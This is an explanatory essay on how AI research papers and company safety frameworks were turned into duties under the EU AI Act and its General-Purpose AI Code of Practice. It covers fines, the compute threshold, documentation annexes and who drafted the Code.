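# How AI research and company safety frameworks become binding codes of practice

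## How a voluntary document becomes an enforceable rule

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ("the Code") is a set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Each company decides whether to sign. The Code is meant to add detail to the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

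Many of the ideas in the EU's Code of Practice predate it. Since 2018 researchers have proposed ways to document and test models, and since 2023 several AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are written policies on how a company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. These documents had no legal force of their own, so companies could ignore the papers and rewrite their own policies. That changes when a legislature, or an authority acting under a statute, ties their content to a legal duty. In the EU, the Code links a few broad duties in the AI Act to the documents that each company writes for itself.

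### The duties and the fines

The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Large language models are the main example. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, and Article 53 applies to every provider. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an online edition of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists four duties. Providers must keep technical documentation of the model, covering its training, testing and evaluation results, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must also publish a summary of the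 content they used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) gives providers of these models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

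Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't name a protocol or a tool. A compliance officer working only from the Act would not know how many tests to run, who should run them, or which result ought to stop a release. Those details have to come from elsewhere, and the obvious source is what researchers and companies have already written.

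Under Article 101 of the Act, as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum once turnover passes EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 100 billion could be fined up to EUR 3 billion. The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, withheld information or documents or supplied misleading ones, failed to carry out a measure the Commission had requested, or refused access to a model the Commission wanted to evaluate. Breaking the Code is not one of these grounds, and much of the argument over how far the Code binds anyone is about this omission.

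The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office can enforce them from 2 August 2026 for new models and from 2 August 2027 for models already on the market.

### From the Act to the Code

Article 56 directs the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Providers may take part in the drafting, and civil society organisations, academics and independent experts may support it. Independent experts wrote the first code between September 2024 and July 2025, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders.

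The code of practice adds detail to the duties in the statute. Article 55, for example, requires providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, turns this duty into a series of commitments, the first of which is that each signatory will adopt a safety framework. The framework must set out risk tiers, which are predefined levels of dangerous capability that trigger specified safeguards when a model reaches them. It must also describe the safeguards for each tier and estimate when the company expects a model to pass the highest tier that its existing models have reached. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it places the model on the market, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

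Research can also become binding less visibly, without an amendment to the Code. The chapter commits signatories to keep their frameworks "at least state-of-the-art", and a recital adds that appropriate measures will often require the state of the art unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A testing method published in 2027 could therefore become part of a signatory's obligations. The effect of this depends on who decides what the state of the art is. In practice, companies will propose an answer and the AI Office will accept or contest it.

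A code has legal effect only after an official assessment. Under the original Article 56, the AI Office and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, jointly assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and published the result. They did this for the Code on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. Digital Policy Alert records that the Commission found the Code met the requirements of Article 56(6) and left the Board to issue its own assessment. According to the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the outcome is that the Code is an "adequate voluntary tool" for demonstrating compliance.

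The original article also let the Commission go further by approving a code through an implementing act, a binding EU measure that it adopts under the supervision of the member states. Approval would have given the code "general validity within the Union", a phrase the Act never defined. On one reading, a code with general validity would have become the only acceptable way to show compliance, even for non-signatories.

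The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, removed the Commission's power to approve codes of practice by implementing act. The law firm Cooley dates its entry into force to 27 July 2026. Parliament and Council reasoned that codes have "limited legal effect", and in particular give no presumption of conformity, so they do not strictly need such approval. Under the same amendment, the Commission alone now assesses the codes, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* shows the new paragraph next to the repealed one.

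The amendment also clarified what Articles 53 and 55 mean by an "approved" code. While two procedures existed, it was debatable which one counted as approval. Parliament and Council state in a recital that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Article 56(9) allows the Commission to write common rules itself and adopt them by implementing act if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or if the assessment finds it inadequate. Companies that dislike the Code have to weigh it against those rules, which would be mandatory.

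### What a signature changes

A company that signs the Code gains an accepted way to argue that it complies, but signing does not prove compliance. Samwald and colleagues describe the Code as a guiding document for demonstrating compliance and state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A signatory could carry out every measure in the safety chapter and still be found to have infringed Article 55, although this would be awkward for the Commission, which has called the same measures adequate.

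The practical benefit of signing is more predictable supervision. The European Commission has announced that its enforcement for signatories will focus on monitoring whether they adhere to the Code, so a company knows in advance which document officials will check it against. Under Article 101, the Commission must also consider commitments made under a code when it sets the amount of a fine. The article does not specify whether commitments should raise or lower the fine, but the Commission will most likely lower it for a company that kept them.

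A provider that does not sign has the same duties as one that does. It must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. Not signing is lawful, but it means more work and probably more requests for information. A company can also sign some chapters and not others. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so, as the European Commission notes, it has to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

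The consequences for a signatory that breaks a commitment are less clear. If a company sends its safety framework to the AI Office two months late, it has departed from the Code, but on the wording of Article 101, lateness alone is not a ground for a fine. The Commission would have to show that the company had infringed the Act, for instance by not properly assessing its model's risks, or that one of the other grounds applied. But the company would immediately lose its easiest evidence of compliance on the point officials have said they will check.

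### Which routes bind most

"Binding" is too broad a term for the Code, though people often use it. Following the Code has a weaker legal effect than following a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request to give detail to a law. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a harmonised standard, companies that follow it receive a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then presume that these companies comply with the law, as far as the standard covers it, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A company that follows the Code gets no such presumption and must still show that it complies. The Act also treats the Code as a stopgap, since providers may rely on it only "until a harmonised standard is published". When the Code appeared, the Commission had not yet requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models.

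American states can make a company's safety framework binding by requiring the company to publish it and then follow it, as California did in 2025 with SB 53. A company that departs from its framework then breaks the law, but the framework's commitments can be weak because the company writes them and may revise them.

Under the 2026 amendments to the AI Act, a company may offer commitments to correct problems when the AI Office investigates certain AI systems, including products the company has built on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office can then make those commitments binding by decision, and Parliament and Council list failure to keep them among the grounds for a fine. Article 93 of the Act has a similar procedure for models with systemic risk. Both procedures attach a penalty directly to a promise that began as voluntary, which signing the Code does not do.

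The table ranks the routes from strongest to weakest by what the law does to a company that departs from the text.

| Route | Who must follow it | Consequence of departing from it |
|---|---|---|
| Duty in the AI Act itself (Articles 53 and 55) | Every provider in scope | Infringement, with fines up to the ceiling in Article 101 |
| Common rules that the Commission adopts by implementing act | Every provider in scope, but only if a code is missing or inadequate | Breach of a binding EU measure |
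| Commitment that the AI Office or Commission has made binding by decision | The company that offered it | Fine for breaking the commitment |
| Statute that holds a company to its own published policy | Companies that the statute covers | Breach of the statute, though the company chose the content |
| Harmonised standard | Nobody | Loss of the presumption of conformity |
| Code of practice | Nobody; signatories undertake to follow it | Loss of the accepted way to show compliance, and closer scrutiny |
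| Research paper or company policy with no law behind it | Nobody | Criticism |

Two of these rankings are debatable. The Code could rank above a harmonised standard, because a company that signs the Code makes a public commitment, while one that applies a standard promises nothing. The table puts the standard ahead of the Code because following it benefits a company more, which gives other companies a stronger incentive to follow it. The ranking of the American statutes depends on what companies write in their policies, since a law that enforces a vague policy may constrain a company less than a detailed code it has signed voluntarily.

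The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are legally binding, and the Code is the officially accepted account of how to meet them. A research proposal therefore carries much more weight once it enters the Code, because a company that wants to use a different method must justify that method to a regulator that can fine it.

### Tracing influence

A rule can resemble an earlier paper without the paper having caused it. Direct testimony about the Code is scarce because the experts who chaired the drafting signed confidentiality declarations that run until July 2030 unless the AI Office releases them. Most of the evidence is therefore in the documents, and it comes in five grades.

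The best evidence of a rule's source is a citation in the rule itself. Each commitment in the opening pages of the safety chapter cites its legal basis in the AI Act. For the commitment to adopt a safety framework, Samwald and colleagues list Articles 55(1) and 56(5) and three recitals.

Shared authorship comes next, where the same person wrote both the proposal and the rule. The cover of the safety chapter names three chairs and six vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, so anyone can compare them with the author lists of earlier papers. A match shows that someone drafting the chapter knew of the idea, but not that this person argued for it or that it got into the text for that reason. The drafters also worked through several rounds of comments from companies, governments and campaigners, which could also explain why the idea was included.

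Matching wording or structure is weaker evidence, though it can be persuasive when the match is unusual enough. Two texts could both recommend "regular testing" by chance, but coincidence is hard to believe if they share an unusual threshold or list the same items in the same order. The usual mistake is to overlook that both texts may have borrowed from a third. For example, the Code requires risk tiers, and AI companies had organised their own policies around similar levels since 2023, but the passage requiring the tiers names no company. The similarity suggests that the drafters drew on company policies, but it alone cannot show which companies' policies they used, or rule out that they took the idea from researchers who had first proposed it to the companies.

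An organisation's own claim of influence is weaker evidence than any of these, because research institutes and advocacy groups report their successes to funders, and companies like to present a new law as a copy of what they already do. Such a claim is mainly useful for identifying which passages to compare. Resemblance alone is the weakest evidence. People who work on the same problem often arrive at the same answer, and some answers, such as testing a model before releasing it, are obvious enough that many people would think of them independently.

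A report on securing model weights by RAND, an American research organisation, illustrates the top grade of evidence for influence, which is a citation. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever steals them has in effect stolen the model. If the Code names the report, the case for influence doesn't need further evidence from authorship or wording, though the citation proves only that the drafters knew the report and thought it worth citing. Whether companies must reach the level of protection that RAND describes depends on where the Code names the report. A reference in a measure that signatories undertake to carry out has much more force than one in a recital or a list of examples.

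The following sections assign one of these grades to each link between a source and a rule. A proposal that appears in an earlier draft of the Code but not in the final text is also evidence, because it shows that the idea reached the drafters and was later removed.

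## 2018 to 2024: research proposals reach the text of the AI Act

Two of the research proposals that later reached the AI Act date from 2018, when machine learning had no standard way to record what a dataset contained or how well a model worked.

### Datasheets and model cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that whoever creates a dataset should write a document describing it, modelled on the sheet that comes with each electronic component and lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The creator would answer questions in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The questions range from routine ones, such as how many items the dataset contains, to ones that could embarrass a company, such as what it paid the crowdworkers, whether the people in the data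 consented, and for which tasks nobody should use the dataset.

Companies influenced the datasheet questions before any legislator saw them. Gebru and colleagues tested the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies and found that the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them through the document. After advice from outside lawyers, they also replaced questions directly about regulatory compliance with questions about the relevant facts. They didn't intend a datasheet to serve as proof of what a dataset contains.

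A model card is a one- or two-page record that accompanies a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed nine sections: basic facts about the model, its intended uses, the conditions that might affect its performance, the choice of measures, the test data, the training data, the results, ethical questions, and remaining warnings and advice. Above all, the paper calls for developers to break down test results by group, such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of groups. One of its sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than it did other people, which an average score would have hidden.

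Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to withhold proprietary details and accepted that some would disclose little about their training data. They also doubted that anyone could standardise model cards enough to prevent misleading ones, at least in the near term. Because a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, they wanted other checks as well, such as third-party audits.

The AI Act of 2024 has two documentation lists for general-purpose models. Annex XI lists what a provider must record for the AI Office, and Annex XII lists the minimum that the provider must tell companies building on the model. The table compares both lists with the two research formats.

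| Subject | Datasheet or model card | Annex XI | Annex XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date, licence, architecture | Model card (date, licence, model type) | Yes, with the number of parameters | Yes, with the number of parameters |
| Intended use | Model card, including uses to avoid | Intended tasks and acceptable use policies | Intended tasks and acceptable use policies |
| Origin of the data | Datasheet, in detail | Type, provenance, quantity, selection and cleaning | Type, provenance and curation |
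| Consent of people in the data, pay of data workers | Datasheet | No | No |
| Test results | Model card, by group | Itemised only for models with systemic risk, and not by group | No |
| Computing power and energy | Datasheet, for collecting the data | Yes, for training the model | No |
| Ethical considerations | Model card | No | No |

Annexes XI and XII keep almost all the basic facts at the top of a model card, but not the results by group, which were the point of the proposal. Annex XI mentions bias only once, in a requirement to document methods for detecting "identifiable biases" in the data "where applicable". Annex XII has no item for test results. A provider can't safely supply only what Annex XII lists, because Article 53 also requires the information to give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

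The readership changed too. Mitchell and colleagues wrote for everyone from software developers to people whom a model might harm. Under Article 53, the technical documentation goes only to authorities, who must keep it confidential, according to the European Commission's edition of the article. The public is entitled to only one of the Article 53 documents, the summary of training content.

The AI Act names two documentation formats from the research, which is stronger evidence of influence than resemblance alone. Recital 89 encourages developers of open-source components to use "widely adopted documentation practices, such as model cards and data sheets". The recital is not binding, however, and this passage concerns components other than general-purpose models. The binding requirements began with Annex IV, the documentation list for high-risk AI systems in the Commission's 2021 proposal.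 It asks for data requirements "in terms of datasheets" and for the data's "scope and main characteristics". Annex XI repeats the second phrase and the request for the "key design choices" and their rationale, but omits the word "datasheets". Its drafters evidently worked from Annex IV. Neither annex cites Gebru and colleagues, and "datasheets" was already a common word in engineering, so only the matching wording links the annexes to their work.

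### The expert group's seven requirements

The Commission's own preparations began with ethics. In 2018 it appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society, and in April 2019 the group published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
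- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The guidelines were voluntary and applied to AI of every kind. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it stated in the explanatory memorandum that it had derived the minimum requirements from the guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had already tried out. A direct citation by the drafters is the best grade of evidence.

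Four of the seven became recognisable duties, but only for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. Human oversight became Article 14 of the proposal, and robustness became part of Article 15, which also covered accuracy and cybersecurity. Data governance became Article 10, while privacy stayed under existing data protection law. Transparency became a duty to give users instructions and keep technical documentation and logs.

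The proposal partly covered accountability and fairness. It required providers to run a quality management system and have their systems assessed, but gave people harmed by a system no right to complain. It also required providers to examine their data for bias, but left accessibility and diverse development teams to voluntary codes of conduct. Environmental sustainability was also left to these codes.

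In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an article of general principles for all AI systems, under which companies would make their "best efforts" to follow six of the seven requirements. The final Act omits this article but lists all seven requirements in Recital 27, which recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, traced much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 decision that serves as a template for EU product-safety laws. They also recalled that members of the expert group had said industry pressure led it to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. The 2021 proposal still banned social scoring by public authorities, most live facial recognition by police, and two kinds of manipulative system. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius doubted that the manipulation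 bans would have much practical effect, because they covered only systems likely to cause someone physical or psychological harm.

### 2023: general-purpose models arrive late

Product-safety law suits products with a known purpose, such as lifts and toys. The Commission's 2021 proposal took the same approach and sorted AI systems by intended use, which left no obvious place for a model that can write poems, screen job applicants and produce computer code. This omission became hard to defend after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The Council and Parliament's changes to the Commission's text included the chapter on general-purpose models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service.

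Parliament adopted its version of the Act on 14 June 2023. Article 28b applied to every provider of a "foundation model", the researchers' term for a large model that others can adapt to many tasks, and set no size threshold. Providers had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained. They had to involve independent experts, govern their training data, test the model throughout its life, and design it to use less energy. They also had to write documentation for companies building on the model and enter the model in an EU database. Providers of generative models had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

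Within days, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University measured how far companies were from meeting these demands. They found 22 requirements in Parliament's text that concerned foundation models and kept the 12 that outsiders could judge from public information. Three of these covered data, two covered computing power and energy, four covered the model itself (capabilities, risks, evaluations and testing), and three covered its deployment. The researchers scored ten providers from 0 to 4 on each requirement, for a maximum of 48 points per provider.

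BigScience, an open research project led by the company Hugging Face, came first with 36 points for its model BLOOM. EleutherAI, a non-profit group, scored 29, Google 27, OpenAI 25, Cohere 23, Stability AI 22 and Meta 21. AI21 Labs, with 8, Anthropic, with 7, and the German company Aleph Alpha, with 5, scored below a quarter of the maximum. Scores were especially low on copyrighted data, energy use and risk mitigation. Openly released models scored better on data and computing power, while closed models scored better on deployment.

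These figures measure disclosure. A low score did not show that a company would have broken the law, because much of the documentation that Parliament wanted would have gone to authorities or business customers, and a company could have had it ready without publishing it. The duties were nonetheless specific enough to grade, and some developers already met most of them. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023), a proposal for reports that could support certification, reproduced the Stanford requirements in a table and built its own format on model cards and data cards. The Stanford group later published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers in a similar way.

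France, Germany and Italy thought Parliament had gone too far. In a joint paper circulated in November 2023, they opposed statutory rules for foundation models and called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Their proposal was stricter than the purely voluntary rules that summaries of the paper often describe. Developers would have had to produce a model card for each foundation model, explaining how it works, what it can do and what its limits are. A public body could have helped write guidelines and check the cards. Sanctions would not have applied at first, but the three governments were willing to consider them later if companies repeatedly broke the codes.

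The model card, first presented at a research conference, now appeared by name in a negotiating paper by the EU's three largest member states. It was the only compulsory element of their proposed scheme, which initially had no penalties. Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the model card, had doubted that it could fill such a role. They expected some cards to be misleading and wanted outside audits as well.

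### The December compromise

Negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission reached a deal on 8 December 2023. It kept the statutory duties backed by fines that Parliament wanted, but kept them short, as the governments wanted. All providers of general-purpose models would have the documentation and copyright duties now in Article 53, and providers of models with systemic risk would also have the safety duties now in Article 55. A code of practice would spell out these duties in detail.

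The final Act kept most of the documentation requirements that the Stanford researchers had used in their grading, but dropped some of the duties to act. Parliament had wanted providers to reduce their models' energy use, but the Act requires them only to record it, and Annex XI accepts an estimate. The Act also dropped the requirement to register general-purpose models in the EU database and the statutory role for independent experts. That role came up again in disputes over the drafting of the Code. The largest change was to risk mitigation, which the draft had required of every foundation model provider and the Act requires only of the few above a threshold.

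### Where the compute threshold came from

Negotiators drew that line using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under *Article 51* of the AI Act, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are calculations, such as multiplications, with numbers that may have a fractional part. The provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

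Developers can estimate the figure with a simple formula. For a standard language model, training compute is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. Each token costs about two operations per parameter when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training process corrects it. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.02 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. An outsider can make the same estimate from the hardware. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion useful operations per second would reach 10^25 in about 29 days.

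The idea of a compute threshold predates the December deal. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in a widely read proposal for regulating the most advanced models, suggested one as a simple first test and gave 10^26 as an example. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number to decide which companies had to report their training runs and safety tests to the US government. About six weeks later, the EU agreed on 10^25. Recital 111 of the Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" but cites no source. The order of events makes American influence on the method likely, but it doesn't explain why the EU chose a lower number. A plausible reason is that negotiators wanted to cover models already on sale, since the Commission said at the time that 10^25 covered OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

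The tenfold difference between the American and European thresholds has a large effect on who has to comply. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, associated the American threshold with training runs that cost about $100 million, which very few companies had attempted, and the European one with runs of about $10 million, which many had. He guessed that the French company Mistral had already crossed the European threshold and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. In line with that prediction, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, later identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25.

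### A good filter or a poor proxy

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI published after the deal, is the fullest defence of compute thresholds. It gives several reasons for preferring training compute to the alternatives. Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, regulators can express it as a number, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. Early measurement matters most for a regulator, because a test of dangerous capabilities needs a finished model, whereas a company knows roughly how much compute it will use when it reserves the chips. The paper defends using thresholds only to pick out models that deserve further scrutiny.

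The usual objection to these thresholds is that compute measures effort, which is becoming less closely tied to danger. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, warned that the thresholds "may quickly become a poor proxy for risk" and that they depart from the principle that law should treat technologies neutrally. A small model trained on the answers of a larger one can come close to its performance with much less training. Developers can also improve results by running a finished model for longer on each question, which adds nothing to its training total. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

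Clark thought the 10^25 threshold would catch too many companies, while Arda (2024), in *Taxonomy to Regulation*, considered it excessively high and wanted more models covered. Both could be right, because a weak proxy will include some harmless models and leave out some dangerous ones. The power to designate smaller models covers some of the omissions. But a model that crosses the threshold is subject to the duties in Article 55 unless its provider persuades the Commission to set aside the presumption. The threshold would be easy to defend if it only triggered a closer look.

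The threshold was still 10^25 in the text of 27 July 2026, although that month's amendments changed other parts of the Act. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the figure by delegated act when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. The Commission adopts a delegated act itself, without new legislation, but Parliament or the Council can veto it.

Outside experts have advised the Commission on how to do this. Between September 2024 and June 2025, its Joint Research Centre ran a pool of specialists whose work informed the Commission's guidelines on which models the duties cover (European Commission, 2025). Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote the study on compute in the resulting *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. They proposed regular reviews of the threshold and suggested that companies notify the Commission when they commit resources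 to a training run. They also asked for clearer rules on how certain a company must be that it will cross the threshold. Lennart Heim co-wrote both this study and the earlier defence from the Centre for the Governance of AI, but this overlap between the research and the official advice came too late to explain the original figure.

EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, from December 2026, puts leading models at around 10^27 operations, a hundred times the EU threshold. Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to using the same threshold in proposed American legislation, arguing that smaller developers would bear costs meant for the largest. The threshold covered one or two models in 2023, but it now covers many that are far behind the best.

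### Did the compromise dilute the duties?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, charges in *Coded for Privileged Access* that the December negotiators "severely watered down" most binding obligations on general-purpose AI after lobbying by technology companies. It says that safeguards against copyright infringement and violations of fundamental rights moved out of the law and into a voluntary code.

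The charge is largely fair when the Act is compared with Article 28b. The Act dropped the duty to mitigate risks for most providers and does not spell out how the rest should perform it. But Article 28b was Parliament's opening position and never had the force of law. The compromise was considerably stricter than the paper by France, Germany and Italy, since it put the duties in the statute and attached fines to them. The copyright part of the charge is also too broad, because Article 53 itself requires the copyright policy and the training summary.

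Defenders of the compromise reply that technical detail goes out of date, and that officials can revise a code much faster than a law. The dates support them, since the Act took more than three years to get from proposal to entry into force, and the experts wrote the Code in about ten months. The Code could also go further than the Act. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found in *Regulating AI Agents* that relatively little in the Act addresses the malicious use of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, while the Code requires extensive measures against misuse. But they worry that leaving so much to providers' discretion, and to standards that industry helps write, could weaken the constraints.

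The Act already had a way to update binding rules quickly, which weakens the argument that a code was needed for speed. Article 53 lets the Commission update Annexes XI and XII by delegated act as technology develops, and every provider within their scope must then follow the new text. Legislators could have put minimum rules for testing and risk mitigation in a similar annex. Instead, they left them to a code that companies may decline to sign and that officials can quickly weaken as well as strengthen.

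## September 2024 to July 2025: who wrote the Code of Practice

The AI Office started work on the Code on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. It opened a public consultation, which drew about 430 submissions, and invited companies, campaign groups, academics and other experts to apply to join the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening plenary, held online on 30 September. Corporate Europe Observatory counted nearly 400 organisations approved to take part.

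Participants could join one or more of four working groups. Group 1 covered transparency and copyright, Group 2 identifying and assessing risks (including model evaluation), Group 3 technical measures to reduce risks, and Group 4 companies' internal risk management. According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote every draft with support from the AI Office, and everyone else commented.

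### Three drafts and a missed deadline

Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, the 13 chairs and vice-chairs, based the first draft on the consultation responses. The Commission released it on 14 November 2024 (*Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and participants had two weeks to comment, until noon on 28 November. The chairs' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 19 December 2024 with comments due by 15 January, which gave participants almost four weeks, including Christmas and New Year. Their *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) came out on 11 March 2025, nearly a month late, with comments due by 30 March.

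The AI Office had planned to finish in April, and Article 56 required the Code to be ready by 2 May. Missing that date had no legal consequence. The important deadline was 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply. The chairs published no drafts after March. The final text appeared on 10 July, 102 days after comments on the third draft closed.

### The thirteen authors

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who applied, and said it looked for expertise, independence, and a balance of countries and genders. IEU Monitoring (2024), a news service, reproduced the Commission's list with a short biography of each person. The table lists their positions, their earlier work, and the part of the Code each was responsible for.

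| Part of the Code | Chair or vice-chair | Position in September 2024 | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Nuria Oliver (co-chair) | Director, ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Human-centred AI |
| Transparency | Rishi Bommasani | Society lead at a Stanford research centre on AI models | Societal impact of general-purpose models |
| Copyright | Alexander Peukert (co-chair) | Law professor, Goethe University Frankfurt | European and international copyright law |
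| Copyright | Céline Castets-Renard | Law professor, University of Ottawa | AI, privacy, copyright and platform law |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (chair) | Associate professor, Medical University of Vienna | AI in science and medicine |
| Risk assessment | Marta Ziosi | Postdoctoral researcher, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Algorithmic bias; standards for the most advanced models |
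| Risk assessment | Alexander Zacherl | Independent systems designer | Helped build technical teams at the UK AI Safety Institute; earlier at DeepMind |
| Risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Professor, Université de Montréal; scientific director of Mila, an AI institute | Deep learning |
| Risk mitigation | Daniel Privitera | Director, KIRA Center, Berlin | Lead writer of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* |
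| Risk mitigation | Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral candidate, University of Cambridge | Co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute as a government adviser; earlier at Mila |
| Company governance | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Fellow, Stanford University | Member of the European Parliament, 2009 to 2019 |
| Company governance | Markus Anderljung | Adjunct fellow, Center for a New American Security | AI regulation and compute governance |
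| Company governance | Anka Reuel | Doctoral candidate, Stanford University | Technical AI governance |

Working Group 1 produced the transparency and copyright chapters. The other three groups' work went into the single chapter on safety and security, which has nine names on its cover.

Bommasani is the clearest case of a researcher turning his own subject into a rule. In 2023 he and his Stanford colleagues graded ten AI providers on how much they disclosed, and the group later published the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 2025 he and Oliver were the only two people named on the title page of the Code's transparency chapter. Shared authorship is the second-best grade of evidence for influence, and with only two names listed, there is little doubt about who was responsible for the text.

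Anderljung is a similar but less certain case. The 2023 proposal he led also suggested a compute threshold, and it called for developers of the most advanced models to assess risks before release, let outsiders scrutinise the model, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The safety chapter contains all three practices. However, eight other people are named on the proposal's cover, and his working group dealt with company governance, while outside scrutiny and risk assessment fell mainly to Samwald's group. The overlap shows that these ideas were present during the drafting, but it can't show that Anderljung was the one who argued for them.

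None of the 13 had written the original papers on datasheets or model cards. If those papers influenced the Code, they must have done so indirectly, through the AI Act's annexes or later research such as Bommasani's.

Several of the authors already knew each other's work well. Three were at Stanford, and two had helped set up the UK AI Safety Institute. Three had also worked on the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an assessment of the evidence by 75 experts. Bengio chaired it, Privitera was its lead writer, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel. The Commission listed none of the 13 as working for a company that develops large models. Eight had listed positions outside the EU, and three were American or Canadian. MediaLaws reported that this started a debate about foreign influence on a document meant to explain EU law.

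### How everyone else took part

Participants could send written comments on each draft through an online questionnaire. A form completed by ACT (2024), an industry group for app developers, shows how this worked for the first draft. Respondents could skip sections that didn't interest them, and the AI Office promised to keep their answers confidential. It also warned them to put everything important in the main text boxes to ensure the chairs engaged with it. General responses fell from about 229 on the second draft to 158 on the third, and responses on risk assessment fell from about 150 to 107.

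Because the comments were confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell which of them changed the text, and much of what is known comes from participants who say that theirs did. One such participant is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together companies, academics and campaigners. Its *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* reports that the organisation contributed to all four working groups and that the final Code reflected most of its recommendations. The Partnership welcomed the template for documenting models, the external evaluations and the wider range of risks.

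The evidence for this influence is weak because the Partnership reported it itself. The Partnership did not compare its submissions with successive drafts, and others had asked for some of the same things. Campaign groups had also protested when the third draft made protections for fundamental rights optional, so the drafters had more than one reason to widen the list of risks. The article is more informative about the Partnership's requests that were not met, such as more guidance on what companies should publish and legal protection for outside evaluators.

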